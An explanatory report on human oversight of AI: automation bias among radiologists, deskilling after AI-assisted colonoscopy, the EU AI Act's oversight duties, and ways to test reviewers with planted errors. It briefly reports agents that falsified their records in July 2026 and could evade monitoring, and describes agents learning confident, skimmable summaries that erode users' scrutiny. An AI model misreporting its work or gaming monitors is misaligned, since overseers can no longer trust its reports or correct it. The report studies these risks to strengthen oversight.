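In MASAI, the AI's influence on radiologists helped on balance, but the same influence does harm when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 27 radiologists, who sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. In the next 40 cases, 12 suggestions were wrong.

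| Experience | Radiologists | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. But the experiment had no readings without AI advice, so the drop in accuracy combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

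AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham in which ten people read 60 cases, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. On healthy scans where the AI marked something harmless, they did better with the tool, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% alone.

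Silent failures, such as a missing mark, may be more dangerous for an overseer than false marks, which a person can examine and dismiss. However, this was a small pilot study.

Both experiments contained far more AI errors than screening normally would. In the Nottingham test, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. If readers' detection rate falls by 32 percentage points on the cancers an AI misses, an AI with that miss rate has to raise detection of the other cancers by about 17 points to compensate, while one that misses 10% has to add less than 4 points. So wrong advice can do serious harm in individual cases even when the AI improves results overall, as it did in MASAI.

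Experience also protects readers more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI wrongly reported one, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each figure is based on only 30 readings.

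AI advice can also lead people to act wrongly on cases they have assessed correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors saw wrong risk estimates for breast scans. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's care to follow the wrong estimate. An organisation that checks only whether its reviewers recognise problems would miss these errors.

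Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received its unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the wrong suggestions.

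### Colonoscopy before and after AI

People who work with an AI system may also lose skills they need when it is absent or wrong. The main medical evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas during the procedure. In a trial cited by Sánchez, with 685 patients, it raised this share from 40.4% to 54.8%.

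In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Sánchez reports that they compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. The same study covered 19 experienced doctors:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Procedures in which doctors found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
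| Share | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had measured.

The study does not prove that AI made the doctors worse. Nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to use AI, and something else may have changed between the two periods. For example, doctors may have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas and done the other procedures without it. If doctors found adenomas in 40% of higher-risk patients and 17% of the rest, the share of higher-risk patients in procedures without AI would have to fall from about 50% to 23% for the patient mix alone to explain the drop. That would be a large change, but the published totals can't rule it out.

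The published interval also matches a simple calculation that treats all 1,443 procedures as independent. Only 19 doctors did them, so the real uncertainty could be larger if a few doctors' results changed sharply. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to having help, rather than lost any ability. A reminder might correct that more easily than it would lost skill.

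Sánchez updated the review's literature search on 20 August 2026 and found no second study that directly measured how doctors performed without AI after they had used it. One author selected the studies and excluded preprints, so the review may have missed some recent work. The Polish result is an early warning that still needs to be replicated, preferably in a study that follows doctors for longer than three months and randomly assigns when each centre starts to use AI.

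An individual doctor would hardly notice such a decline. The average doctor in the study did about 34 procedures without AI in the second period and found adenomas in seven or eight of them, compared with the nine or ten expected at the earlier rate. Most people would attribute a difference of two to luck, so a hospital has to combine many doctors' results to see the change.

The MASAI trial can't show whether radiologists lose skill by using AI. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide whether to read scans with or without AI, so they regularly practised reading unaided. Radiologists at a hospital that used AI for every scan would not get this practice. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on AI if studies show it to be safe.

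### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent products cause this kind of decline. An agent takes over looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, so its user practises both less often. The user then becomes worse at judging the agent's work and approves it more readily.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats users' approvals as evidence of success and trains an agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These encourage users to check even less, which makes their approvals even less reliable for training.

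Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this loop has happened with agents, but it is plausible, since OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings apparently contributed to a similar fault in GPT-4o. The loop can also be avoided. Transpara's developers used biopsy results to identify cancers, and their data included earlier scans in which a cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it. The AI could therefore learn from the radiologists' mistakes instead of copying them. Developers of agents would need a similar independent check on whether approved work was good.

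Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, and medicine offers some evidence on a few of them:

| Remedy | Closest medical evidence |
|---|---|
| Users record their own view before they see the agent's | MASAI radiologists viewed the images before the marks, but they could already see the score |
| Managers plant known errors to see whether users catch them | Experiments with wrong advice show that this can measure automation bias |
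| Users regularly do the task without AI | The Polish study suggests a need for this but did not test it |
| Users rotate between assisted and unassisted work | MASAI radiologists did this by rolling a die, but the trial did not measure its effect |

Other proposals are organisational. A company could enforce breaks, stop rewarding reviewers for the volume they approve, and choose reviewers who do not benefit from approval. It could also track whether people review faster while their approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people may adjust their behaviour to satisfy the measure. Faster review might also mean that a person has become better at reviewing.

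Planted errors are more informative because the right answer is known, but a reliable measurement needs many of them. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 51% to 91%. A company could combine results across a team, as the Polish researchers did.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The mammography experiments give the objection some support, because experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong advice. But they gained that experience by reading scans, and a programmer who starts out with agents may never get equivalent practice.

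The medical evidence doesn't support the broad claim that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Good evidence shows that wrong advice misleads people, but only one weak study examines what happens to their skill afterwards. Regular unaided work still seems worth its modest drawbacks, because it keeps people in practice and would reveal any decline in skill.

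### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A mammogram does not change in response to its score, and the program that scores it had no part in producing it. An agent chooses its actions and often describes them to the person judging them. It may also change its behaviour in response to monitoring, as the agents that falsified their records in July 2026 did. A score that ranks today's agents well could therefore fail on the next version, or on the same agents once they find a way around it.

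Screening also allows time for a second radiologist to read the scan. A risk score for an agent's actions would protect people in the same way only if risky actions were also delayed until a person could review them.

Harmful actions may be much rarer than cancers as well, so an equally accurate score would produce a larger share of false flags.

The check on low-scored scans is the hardest part of MASAI to copy. A radiologist read every one of them, and the researchers then waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A company could have people examine a random sample of the actions that its monitor labels safe. If they examined 3,000 and correctly found nothing wrong, the rate of harmful actions could still be as high as one in 1,000, or up to 200 harmful actions a day in the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents.

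## The European Union's duty of human oversight and tests of human reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls within one of eight sensitive areas, which cover hiring, credit checks, education and the courts, among other uses. A company can appoint a trained reviewer with a working stop button and still not know how many of the system's errors that person finds.

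### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text and marks no change from the July 2026 amendment.

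Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to do the five things listed in the table. The last column shows how Sterz and colleagues match these abilities to the four conditions for effective oversight.

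| Ability in Article 14(4) | Example for a system that ranks job applicants | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Notice that it ranks every foreign diploma low | Epistemic access |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Read the application as well as the rank | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 80 predicts | Epistemic access |
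| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Invite an applicant with a low rank | Causal power, self-control |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt it without leaving half the applicants unranked | Causal power, self-control |

The law requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

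Article 26 covers deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and if it may pose a risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
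- tell workers before using the system at their workplace, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

Companies often treat the second duty as paperwork. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person has time to do it or can overrule the system.

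None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Some guidance already exists, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. European standards bodies are meant to turn the Act's requirements into technical standards. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply, but Sterz and colleagues point out that a court could still find its oversight ineffective.

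### What the legal text leaves out

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. On this view, a company can't fairly blame an overseer whose stop button didn't work. Oversight can also be more or less effective, and a level that is enough for one system may be too low for another.

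The Act barely addresses overseers' intentions. Its fines give companies a reason to comply, but an individual overseer may still have conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the ranking unchanged.

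Another omission is that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. A reviewer might interpret a low score correctly and never learn that the system had received only half of the applicant's CV.

The clause on automation bias may also achieve less than it seems to, because someone can be aware of a bias without being able to resist it. Holding overseers accountable doesn't always help either. If they have to file a report each time they override the system, they may accept advice they believe is wrong because they can't easily justify rejecting it.

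### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested what professionals do with fair and discriminatory AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe three stages:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. To measure job performance, the researchers had them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To measure trustworthiness as borrowers, they lent each person 100 units of play currency that grew to 300, and let the person decide how much to return.
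2. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
3. That summer, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, from the same two countries, each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

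Professionals with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had affected it. The researchers told them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair AI.

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
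| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The AI had little influence. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". But the AI's influence was enough to shift the average preference from women to men.

German professionals also tended to prefer German applicants, and Italian professionals tended to prefer Italian ones. These preferences affected choices about equally with and without AI. The fair AI therefore didn't remove their influence, but the result counts against the worry that a neutral ranking helps prejudiced people discriminate more precisely.

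The experiment is good evidence that a warning and the freedom to override don't reliably remove bias. It compares people who had AI advice with people who had none, not with an AI deciding alone, so it doesn't show that oversight is useless. The generic AI strongly favoured men and people followed it only loosely, so their choices were probably less biased against women than its own would have been. Adding a person may therefore help women if a bank would otherwise let the AI decide, but introducing this AI would hurt them if staff would otherwise decide without one.

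The study also did not test the kind of overseer described in Article 26. The professionals had no special training in overseeing the AI, and the researchers paid them for picking high performers, not for preventing discrimination. The generic AI was the more accurate predictor in the researchers' own checks (about 92% against 85%), so the professionals had a financial reason to follow it. They received no feedback on how their choices had turned out.

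In interviews and workshops with 13 of the experiment's participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers this guidance and data on their performance and possible biases. These measures could plausibly help, but the experiment didn't test them.

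### The case against oversight duties

A more basic objection is that laws require reviewers to do something people are bad at. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches worked.

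People often accept wrong advice from algorithms and reject good advice. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly departed from risk assessments, but often to detain people the assessments had recommended releasing. Training reduced automation bias in some studies but did not eliminate it, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green mentions an exception, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

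Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it must be good enough to justify the change, which judicial discretion doesn't guarantee.

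The reviewer can also be blamed for the system's mistakes. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. But he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it.

Green proposes that public agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it. An agency would first explain in writing why using the algorithm is acceptable, how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would then show that people can oversee the algorithm, first in laboratory tests with ordinary volunteers and then in tests with the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, approves surveillance technology. Monitoring would continue after adoption.

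The criticism that human oversight gives cover to bad systems applies less to the AI Act than to the Wisconsin ruling, because the Act also requires accuracy and robustness and uses oversight to protect against the remaining risks. Green's pessimism about reviewers is also too strong as a general rule, since radiologists working with AI in the Swedish breast screening trial found more cancers without raising more false alarms. But nobody could have known this without the trial, so the result supports the demand for proof. None of the policies Green examined required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

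### Reasons for having a person that don't depend on accuracy

Human oversight is meant to catch errors, but *Better together*, an article about the AI Act, also connects it with fairness, understood as accountability and empathy. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan because the applicant's income fell last year. If she was on parental leave, she may want to explain this to someone who can reconsider the decision and give reasons. Researchers on a project at the Berlin institute HIIG likewise consider human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases.

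European data protection law already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and in many cases gives people the right to ask for human intervention. Someone might reasonably value this right even if human decisions were no more accurate than automated ones, much as a defendant values a hearing, and Green's evidence about errors doesn't refute that view.

But a hearing is worthless if the person conducting it can't change the result. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and felt that they had contributed less to a drone crash, than overseers with one. Feeling less responsible doesn't make someone less responsible, but here the feeling fits the account by Sterz and colleagues, because a person without a real choice lacks causal power. A company can't create accountability by naming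 someone as responsible for a decision that the machine has already made.

The reply therefore justifies a right of appeal better than it justifies Article 14, whose stated aim is to reduce risk. Green adds that a right to human review leaves people to seek that review after a decision has harmed them, and many won't know how. An organisation needs a reviewer who can hear appeals and a way to catch errors that nobody appeals against, and doing one well isn't evidence that it does the other well.

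### Article 14 and a fast agent

Whether Article 14 covers an AI agent depends largely on the agent's intended use. *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the Commission treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer is not enough if the same material indicates that such uses are feasible. A company that adapts a general-purpose agent for recruitment becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then share information such as known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out such adaptation.

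Suppose such an agent takes 3,600 actions an hour as it opens applications, scores them, books interviews and sends rejections. An overseer who needs 30 seconds to read each action can check 120 an hour, or one in 30. To "duly monitor" the agent, the overseer would therefore have to rely on samples, summaries or an automated monitor.

Stopping the agent is also too slow to prevent all harm. If the overseer takes two minutes to notice a fault and press the button, the agent completes another 120 actions. Stopping may then leave the agent in an unsafe state, for example if it has cancelled an applicant's interview but not yet booked the new one.

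People can reverse only some of an AI system's actions. They can correct an applicant's score, but they can't unsend a rejection, and the applicant may accept another job before the employer apologizes.

The deployer could let the agent read and score freely but hold every rejection until a person approves it. If 20 of the agent's 3,600 actions each hour are rejections and each takes 90 seconds to review, a person would spend half an hour reviewing for every hour the agent runs. This arrangement fits the Act's rule that oversight should match a system's autonomy and risks. However, reviewing rejections one at a time wouldn't reveal a scoring system that marks all women down slightly, since each rejection might look reasonable by itself. Somebody would have to compare the results for men and women to find that bias.

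An arrangement that works in one office may also fail in another. Anthropic had a Claude agent run a vending machine, and an improved version did much better at the company's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The deployer should therefore test oversight where people will use the system, and not rely only on the provider's test before sale.

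### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A regulator could measure oversight by planting known errors in reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. Articles 14 and 26 don't require such a test, but its results would be much better evidence that oversight works than an organisational chart.

The main alternative is to measure how often reviewers disagree with the system. European and British data protection guidance treats near-constant agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. This measure can expose reviewers who approve outputs without checking them, but frequent disagreement doesn't prove good oversight. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often disagreed with the AI, but discrimination remained.

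For the recruiting system, testers could write pairs of fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, give the woman in each pair a lower grade, and count how often reviewers correct the grade. The fictional applicants must be convincing, and no planted decision should affect a real person. Anthropic met the second condition in its permission-prompt experiment by changing only the text that testers saw.

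The test also has to include correct advice, because reviewers can do more harm than good by overriding it. If a share b of the system's recommendations is wrong, and reviewers correct a share c of those but spoil a share f of the right ones, review reduces the number of errors only if

bc > (1 − b)f

Suppose 5% of 10,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who correct 40% of the 500 errors remove 200. If they also overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, they add 285, leaving the company with 85 more errors than it would have had without review. To break even, they could overturn only about 2.1% of the correct recommendations. This calculation assumes that all errors do equal damage, but a regulator could give more weight to the worse ones.

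Measuring a catch rate reliably takes many planted errors. If a team catches 90 of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 82% to 95%. If one case in 100 is planted, reviewers must check 10,000 cases to see 100 planted ones. At 90 seconds each, that is 250 hours of work, of which the planted cases add only 2.5 hours. Planting errors more often would produce an estimate sooner but might make reviewers more alert than usual.

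Testers should also find out why the reviewer let each error through. If the reviewer did not see the relevant information, the provider may need to change the display. If the reviewer recognised the error but had no authority to correct it, the deployer has failed to give the support that Article 26 requires. A reviewer who had both the information and the authority but still approved the output may be tired, badly motivated or under pressure to approve.

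For an AI agent, the regulator should test the controls as well as the people. Staff could press the stop button at 50 random moments on an isolated copy of the system and count the actions that still go through. They could then pick 50 completed actions and try to undo them.

Planted errors test reviewers best when everyone agrees on the right answer. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. Testers could plant a clear breach of the eligibility rules, but many allocations have no single correct answer. For those, a regulator would have to examine the reasons reviewers give and who receives assistance over time.
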